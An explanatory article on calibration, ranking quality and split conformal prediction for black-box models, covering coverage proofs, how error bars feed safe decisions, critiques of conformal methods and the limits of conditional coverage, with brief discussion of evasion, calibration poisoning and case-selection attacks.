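# Uncertainty estimates for black-box models and adversarial inputs, and why safe decisions need them to be correct

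## Coverage, calibration and prediction sets

An uncertainty estimate, or error bar, indicates how far a prediction may be wrong. A 30 percent chance of rain in a weather forecast is one example, and the margin of error in an election poll is another. Predictions from machine-learning models need error bars too, but these are harder to obtain. A large neural network has no short formula for working out its errors in advance. Many users can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and in some uses, such as spam filtering, a few of the people supplying inputs want the model to fail.

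*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a doctor who works online and uses an image model to help her judge photographs of skin conditions. Suppose the model labels one photograph psoriasis. The label alone gives the doctor little information. The developer could add a probability, such as 52 percent. The developer could also supply a confidence score used only to rank cases, so that the doctor spends her time on the photographs with the lowest scores. Or the developer could replace the single label with a prediction set, a list such as "psoriasis, eczema or melanoma", and state how often lists made this way contain the true condition.

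### Probabilities and rankings

A calibrated probability is a stated probability that matches the frequency with which such statements come true. If the model puts the chance of melanoma at 20 percent on a large number of photographs, about 20 percent of those photographs should turn out to show melanoma. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the condition for a yes-or-no outcome Y (1 for yes) and a model output f(X) as

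P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X).

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all cases given the same probability, the share of positives equals that probability. Calibration does not require the outputs to distinguish between cases. A model that gives every patient the population's average rate of melanoma is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot show which patients are more likely to have melanoma.

Most neural networks that choose among several answers give each answer a softmax score. The network's last step scales these scores so that, like probabilities, they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Hullman and colleagues point out that this scaling does not guarantee that the scores match observed frequencies. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, the average distance between the stated probability and the frequency observed among cases with that stated probability.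 Since few cases share exactly the same output, practitioners group similar outputs into bins and compare averages within each bin. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the binned estimate can be arbitrarily far from the true error.

A good ranking only requires that correct predictions tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the confidence values are. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a study of 523 image classifiers, measures this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

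Confidence scores can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the skin model is right on 60 photographs out of 100, and reports a confidence of 0.99 on each of those and 0.95 on each of the other 40. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, and a doctor who knew about the pattern could catch every error. But none of the 40 answers given with 95 percent confidence is correct, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.39. If the model instead reported 0.60 on all 100 photographs, its calibration error would drop to zero, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5 because the scores would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

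Developers often adjust a model's probabilities after training, using extra labelled data. One popular method, temperature scaling, stretches or compresses all the probabilities by a single rule. This can make them match the observed frequencies, but it does not rank the cases any better. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports this pattern on two image collections. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error but did not change the shortfall in selective performance, meaning accuracy on the cases that remain when the model may decline those it is least sure of. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, improved both because they changed how the cases were ranked.

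Recalibration can even make a model's confidence scores worse at ranking cases. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method with the best overall calibration replaced the original scores with about ten distinct values. This tied cases whose scores had differed slightly, which made the ranking worse in most of the experiments. For language models, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between calibration and ranking quality was generally low and sometimes close to zero. A vendor who advertises a well-calibrated model has therefore said little about whether its confidence separates good answers from bad ones.

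### Split conformal prediction

Prediction sets come with a different kind of promise. Their coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. The user chooses a miscoverage level α, the share of misses that he or she is willing to accept, and asks for sets C(X) such that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1, the prediction sets should contain the true condition at least 90 percent of the time. This alone is easy to achieve, because a set that lists every known skin condition always contains the right one. Smaller sets are more useful, and the difficulty is keeping them small while maintaining the required coverage.

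The standard method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed between 1996 and 1999. Vovk had been a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and the method grew out of Kolmogorov's attempts to define what makes a finite sequence look random. Statisticians had built related "tolerance regions" as early as the 1940s. The original version of conformal prediction requires a lot of computation because it retrains the model for every candidate answer to every new case. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced split conformal prediction, which trains the model only once. This is now the most widely used form, and it suits models that their users cannot retrain.

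Split conformal prediction needs a model and a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. The user sets the width of the error bar from these examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that tells how badly a candidate answer y fits the model's output for the input x. Higher is worse. For a classifier, a simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
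2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true answer.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up".)
4. For a new input, go through all the possible answers and keep every one whose score does not exceed the threshold. The answers that remain form the prediction set.

With n = 99 photographs with known diagnoses and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If this score is 0.88, an answer stays in the set when 1 minus its probability is at most 0.88, that is, when the model gives it at least 12 percent. If the model gives a new photograph 52 percent for psoriasis, 27 for eczema, 14 for melanoma and 7 for ringworm, the prediction set contains psoriasis, eczema and melanoma. If it gives the next photograph 95 percent for eczema, the set contains only eczema.

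The same method works for numerical predictions. *On conformal prediction*, an explanatory blog post, describes an admissions officer who wants a range for an applicant's final grade average but has a neural network that predicts only a single number. Here the natural score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, the difference between the actual grade and the predicted one. If the 90th smallest error among 99 former students is 0.4 grade points and the network predicts 3.1 for a new applicant, the prediction set is the interval from 2.7 to 3.5.

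That interval has the same width for every applicant, which is a weakness if some grades are much harder to predict than others. Dividing the error by an estimate of the noise in each case gives wider intervals where the noise is greater. Another option is to model the lower and upper ends of the likely range and then move both outwards or inwards by a constant. For classifiers, a common alternative is to add up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one. All of these scores give the same coverage guarantee, but the resulting sets differ in size and shape. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

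### Why the coverage holds

The promise rests on an argument about ranks. Nobody yet knows the true answer for the new photograph, but that answer has a score, which together with the 99 calibration scores makes 100. If the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, and no scores are tied, the new score's rank in the sorted order is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100.

The procedure tests every possible answer, including the true one. It keeps the true answer exactly when its score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, that is, when at most 89 calibration scores are lower. The true answer's score then ranks among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores. All 100 ranks are equally likely, so the set contains the true answer with probability 90/100.

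For other values of n and α, the same reasoning gives a coverage of k/(n+1), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. This coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only increase the coverage.

The "n+1" in the recipe accounts for the new case, and it matters when there is little data. Suppose there are ten calibration examples and α = 0.1. Someone might use the ninth smallest score as the threshold, since nine is 90 percent of ten, but the true coverage would be 9/11, or about 82 percent. The rule uses the tenth, which gives coverage of 10/11, or about 91 percent. With fewer than nine examples, no finite threshold can guarantee 90 percent coverage, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

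This argument assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the calibration and test cases in any way leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. Cards from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable because every order is equally likely, even though the cards are not independent (an ace on top makes an ace in second place less likely). If the clinic's patients or cameras change after calibration, the new score may well tend to rank near the top, and the argument no longer holds.

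The argument assumes nothing about the model, which may be badly trained or wrong in ways nobody has noticed. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are pure noise. The prediction sets are then random selections of answers, just large enough to contain the truth 90 percent of the time. A poor model therefore makes the sets less precise but does not reduce their coverage. The training data also does not have to resemble the calibration data. A hospital can buy a model trained on another continent, calibrate it on its own patients and obtain valid coverage for patients like them.

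The guarantee of 1 − α requires the user to fix the model and the score before looking at the calibration set. Scores on the training examples can't be used instead, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data, so the threshold would be too low. A subtler mistake is to calibrate two models, keep the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and report its prediction sets as if it had been the only candidate. The guarantee then no longer applies, as Angelopoulos and colleagues ask students to consider in an exercise.

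### What one calibration set delivers

The 90 percent in the rank argument is an average over both the random new case and the random draw of the calibration set. But a hospital usually draws one calibration set and keeps using it. If the 99 photographs happen to be easy ones, the threshold will be too low for every later patient.

The size of this effect can be calculated exactly if the cases are independent draws from one population (exchangeability alone is not enough) and the scores have no ties. For a given threshold, the coverage is the share of all future cases whose true answers score at or below it. Replacing each calibration score with the share of the population that scores no higher turns the 99 scores into 99 random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The hospital's coverage is the 90th smallest of these numbers, so it follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, a bell-like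 curve on the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is 90/(90 + 10) = 0.90. Its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), here 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 0.03.

So a hospital that aims for 90 percent coverage may well be getting 87 or 93 percent without knowing it. Coverage falls short of 90 percent in a little under half of all calibration sets of this size, and below 85 percent in about one out of seventeen. Halving the spread takes about four times as many examples. With 1,000 calibration examples, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 percent.

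A user who cannot accept an even chance of coverage below 90 percent can choose a higher threshold. If the hospital uses the 94th smallest of its 99 scores instead of the 90th, coverage reaches 90 percent in about 94 percent of calibration sets, but the prediction sets are somewhat larger.

These fluctuations are larger than the correction that makes the guarantee exact. *On conformal prediction* compares the conformal threshold with the plain 90th percentile of the held-out scores, which a sensible person might pick without any theory. With 100 examples, the two differ in average coverage by about one percentage point, while the random choice of calibration examples moves coverage by three points in either direction. The post concludes that most of the benefit comes from a good score and from holding data back, and that the correction matters mainly when the calibration set is small or α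 is very low. This seems right about the size of the effect, but the correction takes no extra effort, and without it average coverage would be slightly below the guaranteed level.

Both kinds of average describe performance over many cases, not the uncertainty for an individual patient. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes present conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which repeats an old misreading of the 95 percent confidence interval. No method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for every individual input without further assumptions or sets too large to be useful.

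### Access, shift and attack

Split conformal prediction doesn't require access to a model's inner workings, which is why it appears so often in work on black boxes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its next word. White-box access gives full access to the system, including the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), and allows the user to train the model further. The paper also uses the term outside-the-box access for access to documentation, training data and other information about how the developer built the system.

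*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and distinguishes it from access to probabilities. Statisticians tend to use the term more loosely, calling a model a black box whenever their method doesn't use its internals, even if the model outputs a full list of probabilities, as the skin model does. This matters in practice because a service that returns only the word "psoriasis" gives its users far less information for building a nonconformity score.

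Distribution shift is a difference between conditions during calibration and conditions during use. It can happen unintentionally, for example when a clinic buys new cameras or begins to see younger patients.

An attacker causes changes on purpose, and any claim of safety against attackers depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. For the skin clinic, a threat model might allow an attacker to alter every pixel of a photograph by up to 2 percent and to query the model a thousand times without seeing its weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's official vocabulary for the field, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

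An evasion attack changes the input at the time of use. In a well-known case, researchers made small changes to the image of a stop sign, and a vision model classified it as a speed limit sign. A poisoning attack happens earlier and changes the data the model learns from. With prediction sets, an attacker can also target the calibration data. The threshold in the worked example is one of only 99 calibration scores, so someone who can add false labels or doctored photographs to the calibration set can move the threshold without changing the model.

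## Why a safe decision needs a correct error bar

When an attacker moves the threshold or a clinic buys new cameras, the prediction sets may contain the true answer less often than the developer promised. This does harm only if someone relies on the promised rate to make a decision.

1. When someone decides under uncertainty, the best action changes at some error rate.
2. The decision maker acts on the error rate that the model or its developer reports.
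3. The rule that turns the report into an action is the best rule only if the report is true.
4. A wrong report can therefore turn a safe rule into a harmful one.

### The switching point

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a crossing and must either stop or proceed. Stopping causes a loss of 2, in whatever unit the operator uses for lost time and damage. Proceeding causes no loss if the way is clear and a loss of 100 if it is not. If p is the probability of an obstacle, the average loss from proceeding is 100p, which is less than 2 when p is below 2 percent. In general, if caution always causes a loss of c and an error causes a loss of L, the best action changes at p = c/L. If an error caused a loss of 10,000, the robot should stop once p reaches 0.02 percent. The higher the stakes, the smaller the error rates the operator has to know accurately.

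Not every decision has a switching point. If the skin doctor would prescribe the same cream for psoriasis and eczema, her treatment doesn't depend on how often the model confuses the two. A wrong report is also harmless if it falls on the same side of the switching point as the truth. The robot should proceed whether the error rate is 0.1 percent or 1 percent, so confusing those two rates doesn't change its decision. But a developer seldom knows the switching point of everyone who will use the model, and a correct report serves all of them.

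The second premise describes a common practice. The 2025 paper *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* describes how hospitals could use thresholds on a model's uncertainty to choose between immediate action and monitoring, with further tests for cases in between. It also cites FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare that requires models to provide calibrated uncertainty outputs. The premise fails when a doctor ignores the reported number or corrects it for something she knows about the patient. If she corrects it, however, she acts on her own error bar, and the same argument applies to that one.

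### Acting on a calibrated forecast

The third premise needs the most support, and the best rule depends on what the decision maker wants. The simplest case is someone who wants the highest utility on average, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, recall a result that goes back to the 1990s: if the forecasts are calibrated, such a person can do no better than to act as if every forecast were true. For a forecast that gives each answer y the probability p(y), this means choosing the action a with the largest value of

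Σ p(y) × u(a, y),

where u(a, y) is the utility of taking action a when the true answer is y.

If the forecast is calibrated, then among all the crossings where it puts the chance of an obstacle at 1 percent, 1 percent really do have an obstacle. The forecast therefore gives the true average cost of each action in this group, which is 1 for proceeding and 2 for stopping. The same holds for the group at every other forecast probability, so choosing the action with the lower average cost in each group gives the lowest total cost. If 5 percent of the crossings in the first group have an obstacle instead, the average cost of proceeding is 5, and the robot should have stopped at all of them.

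The result holds for every utility function. If one operator assigns a collision a loss of 100 and another assigns it a loss of 1,000, both can use the same forecasts, and each will do as well as those forecasts allow.

In practice forecasts are only roughly calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) surveys ways of measuring the remaining error and what each measure means for people who act on the predictions. If the stated probability is off by at most ε, the robot's expected loss per crossing is at most 100ε higher than if it acted on the true probability. An error of one percentage point therefore adds at most 1 to the expected loss, or up to 100 if the loss from a collision is 10,000.

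Acting on a calibrated forecast is the best policy only among those that use the forecast alone. A doctor who has spoken to the patient may well do better by combining the forecast with what she has learned. For reasons like this, the 2024 blog post *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* treats calibration as enough for good decisions only in a restricted sense. A calibrated model can also be nearly useless, like the one that gives every patient the average rate of melanoma. If one crossing in a hundred has an obstacle and the model always reports a 1 percent chance of one, the robot always proceeds, at an average loss of 1. With perfect forecasts it would stop only at the obstacles, at an average loss of 0.02.

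### A floor on utility

Some people care less about the average than about avoiding a bad result. Kiyani and colleagues consider a decision maker who wants a floor on utility that holds with high probability. For each input x, he or she chooses an action a(x) and states a floor ν(x), such that

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, the utility must reach the stated floor in at least 95 percent of cases. The aim is to make the floor as high as possible on average. In finance, the level that a result reaches with a chosen probability is called the "value at risk".

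Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets designed for the purpose contain all the information this person needs. The best way to use them is the max-min rule, which is to take the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. Suppose a cream has a utility of 100 for psoriasis or eczema and 0 for melanoma, which it leaves untreated, while a biopsy has a utility of 95 in all three cases. If the set contains psoriasis, eczema and melanoma, the worst result is 0 with the cream and 95 with the biopsy, so the doctor orders a biopsy. If the set contains only psoriasis and eczema, the worst result with the cream is 100, so she prescribes it.

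The theorem holds because, if the set contains the true answer, the utility can't be lower than the worst case within the set. So if the sets have 95 percent coverage, that worst case is a lower bound on the utility at least 95 percent of the time.

A method that doesn't use prediction sets cannot achieve a higher floor. For any method that meets the requirement, we can collect, for each input, all the answers for which its action would reach its stated floor. These answers form a prediction set with at least 95 percent coverage, because the method reaches its floor at least 95 percent of the time. Applying the max-min rule to this set gives a floor at least as high as the original one.

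The best sets for this purpose are not necessarily the smallest. In split conformal prediction, asking for more coverage raises the threshold, so the sets can only grow. Kiyani and colleagues show that the ideal sets for a utility floor need not grow this way. Their practical procedure, Risk-Averse Calibration, works with any black-box model and keeps the guarantee without assumptions about the data distribution. In their experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendation, it gave higher utility than several other conformal methods at each level of risk they tested.

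All of this depends on the stated coverage being correct. If sets with a stated coverage of 95 percent contain the truth only 80 percent of the time, the doctor's floor may fail in one case out of five. She could not detect this from the max-min rule, which uses only the answers in the set.

### Losses outside the set

The max-min rule also ignores how bad the result is when the set misses the true answer. A floor at α = 0.05 may fail in one case out of twenty, and the rule selects the same action whether the loss in those cases is 100 or a million. In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) therefore return to the average loss, but for someone who has a prediction set and no reliable probabilities.

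They describe the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent. The decision maker sees the set and picks an action. The opponent then chooses how likely each outcome is, trying to make the expected loss as large as possible, but must leave at least 1 − α of the probability inside the set. The opponent does best by putting 1 − α on the worst outcome inside the set and α on the worst outcome outside it. If nothing outside is worse, all of the probability goes on the worst outcome inside. This gives a worst-case expected loss of

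worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the bracket counts only if it is positive. The best policy is to choose the action for which this total is smallest. When α is 0, it reduces to the max-min rule.

Now suppose the robot has the prediction set {clear}. If it proceeds, the worst loss inside the set is 0 and the worst loss outside is 100, so the total is 100α. If it stops, it loses 2 in either case.

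| Miss rate α | Proceeding: worst-case expected loss | Stopping: loss | Action with the smaller loss | Max-min rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | proceed | proceed |
| 0.02 | 2 | 2 | either | proceed |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2 | stop | proceed |
| 0.36 | 36 | 2 | stop | proceed |

The max-min rule compares only the losses inside the set, 0 for proceeding and 2 for stopping, so it proceeds whatever α is. This is reasonable for someone who wants a lower bound on the outcome and accepts the risk of falling below it, but not for someone who bears the loss from every collision.

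The formula can only use the reported miss rate, which may differ from the true one. Suppose the developer reports α = 0.01, and mud on the camera then raises the true miss rate to 0.36. The robot still proceeds, and its expected loss can reach 36 per crossing, eighteen times the loss from stopping. Proceeding would be the best choice if the reported rate were correct, so the rule is harmful here only because that rate is wrong.

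The proof assumes that the miss rate holds for each individual input. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that this is generally impossible when inputs vary continuously, and in practice they use sets with ordinary average coverage. Their evidence that the policy still helps comes from experiments on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, where their method made fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule. The improvement was largest where misses were very harmful.

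The robot example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the robot's set is {clear} at one crossing in ten and contains both outcomes at the other nine. The larger sets never miss, so a true average miss rate of 1 percent allows a miss rate of 10 percent at the crossings where the robot proceeds. At that rate, its expected loss there is 10, even though the developer reported average coverage correctly.

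### Recht's objections

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that coverage is what decision makers need. Jessica Hullman lists his objections and replies to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024).

One objection is that researchers on conformal prediction care too much about guarantees and too little about whether the resulting sets are useful. Recht points out that two data points are enough to guarantee 95 percent coverage, because the standard recipe then puts every possible answer in the set. He also objects that the guarantee is an average over cases and over possible calibration sets. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) answers part of this objection by proving that split conformal prediction comes close to its target coverage with high probability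 for the calibration set the user has. The average over cases remains a limitation, as the robot's 10 percent miss rate shows.

Recht's second objection is that decisions change the data. If a doctor treats patients according to the prediction sets, later patients may no longer resemble those in the calibration set. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, a 2024 paper, describes the same problem in AI systems that choose their own next data point, where changes in the data can accumulate until standard uncertainty estimates fail. It extends conformal guarantees to such feedback loops. Recht's objection is a good reason to doubt a reported error rate, but it does not show that an incorrect error rate is harmless.

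His most direct challenge concerns recourse, the ability to correct a bad decision later. With several chances to do so, he writes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". He thinks that making a single prediction and then correcting course leads to nearly optimal decisions in such cases.

Being able to recover from mistakes makes an accurate error bar less important, to the extent that it reduces the harm they do. Suppose the robot can detect an obstacle late and back away, so that wrongly proceeding has a loss of 5 instead of 100. The miss rate above which it should stop then rises from 2 percent to 40 percent. Even if the true miss rate is 36 percent, proceeding has an average loss of 1.8, compared with 2 for stopping, so a false report of 1 percent doesn't make the decision worse. But if the robot can't undo a collision, the threshold stays at 2 percent, and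 the same false report leads it to proceed at an average loss of 36.

Medicine often falls between these cases. Hullman agrees that a doctor can revise a treatment plan, but replies that a set of possible diagnoses may lead a hurried doctor to consider a condition she would otherwise have overlooked. A reader adds that the options left after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than those at the start. In another comment, the statistician Andrew Gelman distinguishes a long series of small decisions, in which one can keep adapting, from a single large one. His example is a candidate predicted to receive 49 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Reporting only that the candidate will lose would be a serious mistake, because the candidate wins about 37 percent of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution.

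Others have responded by dropping prediction sets altogether. *Conformal Decision Theory*, a 2023 paper, calibrates decisions directly and argues that people in fields such as robotics and logistics ultimately judge an algorithm by its decisions. This avoids having to turn a set into an action. But the user still relies on a claim about how often, or how badly, the decisions go wrong, and if that claim is false, it can do the same damage as a false claim about coverage.

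Recht has since questioned how much calibration reveals about a forecaster's knowledge. In *Calibrated Games*, a post from April 2026, he describes forecasting as a repeated game in which the forecaster states a probability, sees the outcome and receives a score. A forecaster who knows the scoring method in advance can achieve calibration by mechanically correcting for past errors, without knowing anything about sport, weather or elections. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives algorithms of this kind for calibration and for a version of conformal prediction in which outcomes arrive one at a time.

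This is a strong objection to treating calibration as a sign of expertise, but a weaker one to the argument about safe decisions, which requires the reported rates to be true however the forecaster arrived at them. A robot that acts on calibrated but uninformative forecasts will miss many chances to do better, but its operator will still have a correct estimate of the average loss from its decisions.

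### Rankings inside the set

Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set does not indicate which of its answers are more likely, so coverage alone does not make clear how a doctor should use the set. Calibrated probabilities would let her weigh the possible mistakes by how much each one matters to her.

With the utilities given earlier, a doctor who wants the best average result should order a biopsy when the chance of melanoma exceeds 5 percent. Suppose two patients have the same prediction set, {psoriasis, melanoma}, but the first has a 2 percent chance of melanoma and the second has a 30 percent chance. The cream has an expected utility of 98 for the first patient and 70 for the second, compared with 95 for a biopsy. The doctor should give the first patient the cream and order a biopsy for the second, but she can't tell the two cases apart from their prediction sets.

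A reader of Hullman's post *Conformal prediction and people* (2024) makes a similar point about people on probation. Suppose one person has a 10 percent risk of committing a violent crime and an 80 percent risk of committing a non-violent one, while another has risks of 20 percent and 5 percent. If a violent crime counts as five times as bad as a non-violent one, the first person has the higher weighted risk, 1.3 against 1.05. If it counts as ten times as bad, the second person does, 2.05 against 1.8. An official who has the probabilities can apply either weighting, but one who has only a list of possible outcomes can't make the comparison.

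Whether this is a defect depends on the user's aim. The missing probabilities are a loss for someone who wants the highest average utility, but the theorem of Kiyani and colleagues implies that well-designed sets leave out nothing useful for someone who wants a minimum utility guaranteed with high probability. Adding probabilities is an improvement only if they are calibrated. If the model assigns a 2 percent chance of melanoma to patients whose true chance is 30 percent, the doctor will prescribe the cream with more confidence than the set alone would have given her.

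### Rankings instead of error rates

For some tasks, such as choosing which photographs a doctor should review first, error rates are unnecessary as long as the model ranks its cases well.

A decision that depends on the level of risk needs correct probabilities as well as a correct ranking. Suppose the robot's model reports a tenth of the true probability of an obstacle at every crossing. The order of the crossings is unchanged, so the AUROC, which measures ranking quality, is unchanged too. But where the model reports 1 percent, the true probability is 10 percent, and the robot proceeds at an average loss of 10 when it could have stopped at a loss of 2. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix is a Matrix of Confusion*, an essay on medical models, argues more generally that AUROC may be the right answer to a different question from the one prediction is meant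 to address.

The operator could keep the ranking and look for a safe cut-off by checking how often crossings with similar scores have obstacles. That requires labelled examples from the conditions in which the robot will work. It also means estimating the error rate near the cut-off, so the operator still depends on that estimate being correct.

### Wide error bars

Very wide error bars guard against false confidence, but they can make a decision maker too cautious to be useful. Kiyani and colleagues point out that a decision maker can always be safe by never acting, and that trivial sets can always control a measure of risk, but neither is of practical use. Suppose one crossing in a thousand has an obstacle. A robot whose set always contains both outcomes stops every time under the max-min rule, with a loss of 2 per crossing. Proceeding every time without any model would give an average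 loss of 0.1.

The robot has a safe option, but a doctor may not. Operating may be dangerous if the patient does not have a tumour, and delaying may be dangerous if the patient does. Adding more diagnoses to the set then makes the worst case worse for both choices without helping her decide between them.

When the error bar takes the form of a probability, extra width can even hide a danger. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an online essay, discusses satellite operators, who have to decide when the risk of a collision justifies moving a satellite. Suppose tracking data predicts a direct hit, and the satellites collide if their centres pass within 10 metres of each other. If the error in their relative position follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of the two directions across the line of flight, the probability of a collision is

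1 − exp(−10² / 2σ²).

With σ = 10 metres, the collision probability is 39 percent. With σ = 1 kilometre, it is 1 in 20,000, because the probability is spread over a much larger area. An operator who moves the satellite whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 would act in the first case but not the second. If the tracking is accurate to 10 metres but someone has reported 1 kilometre to be cautious, the satellite stays on a course with a 39 percent chance of collision. A prediction set for the relative position, centred on the predicted direct hit, would include a collision at either width. An operator using the max-min rule would therefore move the satellite both times, though very wide sets would also lead to many unnecessary manoeuvres.

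## Average coverage and coverage for the case at hand

Split conformal prediction guarantees 90 percent coverage on average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for a group on which the model does badly. Suppose 5 percent of the skin clinic's photographs come from old phones with poor cameras. The prediction sets contain the true condition for 92.1 percent of patients with newer phones, but for only 50 percent of patients with old ones. The average is 0.95 × 92.1 + 0.05 × 50, or 90 percent, so the developer's guarantee still holds.

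This can easily happen because the method uses one threshold for all photographs. The model tends to give the true condition a lower probability when the photograph is blurred, so the nonconformity score is higher. But only one calibration photograph in twenty comes from an old phone, and the other nineteen largely determine the threshold.

Coverage averaged over all cases is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the coverage for a particular group or input. In its strictest form it requires

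P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will probably lower their blood pressure. Her statements could have 95 percent marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

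A correct average limits how uneven coverage can be. If more than 20 percent of patients had coverage below 50 percent, they alone would push the overall miss rate above the permitted 10 percent. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves more generally that for any δ between 0 and 1, a share of at least 1 − δ of inputs has coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. This bound is useless for the worst 5 percent of patients, because the sets could miss all of them and still account for only half of the permitted misses.

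A sharper bound uses V, the variance of coverage across inputs, and replaces 1 − α/δ with 1 − α − √(V(1−δ)/δ). In the clinic V is about 0.0084, and for δ = 0.05 the bound is 50 percent, which is exactly right. But V is hard to measure. Colombo estimates the coverage at each input from a few similar cases, about five in a dataset on crime in American communities. At 95 percent coverage, chance alone gives these estimates a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/5, or 0.0095. The estimates of V for that dataset lie between 0.007 and 0.010, so we can't tell from them whether coverage varied.

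### Attack by selection

Suppose a rival clinic wants the online doctor to make mistakes, so it refers many patients with old phones to her. Their photographs are genuine, so a check for doctored images would find nothing. Coverage for these patients is 50 percent, so if they make up half of her cases, her overall coverage falls to 70 percent. The rival can find the weak group with black-box access and some photographs whose diagnoses it knows. If it submits twenty from each type of phone, it should see about eighteen correct sets for newer phones and ten for old ones.

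Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, describe such changes with a weight f(x) for how much more or less often each input appears than it did during calibration. They show that coverage is 1 − α at every input exactly when it is 1 − α under every such reweighting. Full conditional coverage would therefore protect the doctor against anyone who selects cases by their inputs. If f is 1 for old phones and 0 for all others, coverage under the reweighting is the coverage for old phones. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) notes that the same equivalence holds for any set of inputs.

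A rival who knows the diagnoses can do more damage by submitting each photograph in advance, noting which prediction sets miss the true condition, and referring only those patients. Coverage for them is zero. Even full conditional coverage wouldn't prevent this, because it allows the sets to miss for 10 percent of patients of every kind.

### Why no method can cover every input

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no method can usefully guarantee full conditional coverage if the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the data and the calibration set is finite. The result applies to inputs that have probability zero by themselves, as any exact value of a continuous measurement does.

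Suppose the skin model distinguishes 40 conditions, and imagine a second world identical to ours except that everyone with one particular photograph has ringworm. That exact photograph has probability zero, so calibration sets have the same distribution in both worlds. In the second world, the method must list ringworm for this photograph at least 90 percent of the time. It receives the same data in our world, so it must list ringworm just as often here. The same argument works for each of the other 39 conditions, so the prediction set for this photograph contains at least 36 conditions on average. For a numerical prediction, the argument applies to every number, so the expected length of the set is infinite.

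Vovk's version allows exceptions on a set of inputs with total probability zero, so his proof changes the data distribution in a small region instead of at a single point. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a shorter proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* and point out that a method with this guarantee can do no better than one that randomly lists every answer 90 percent of the time and no answers otherwise.

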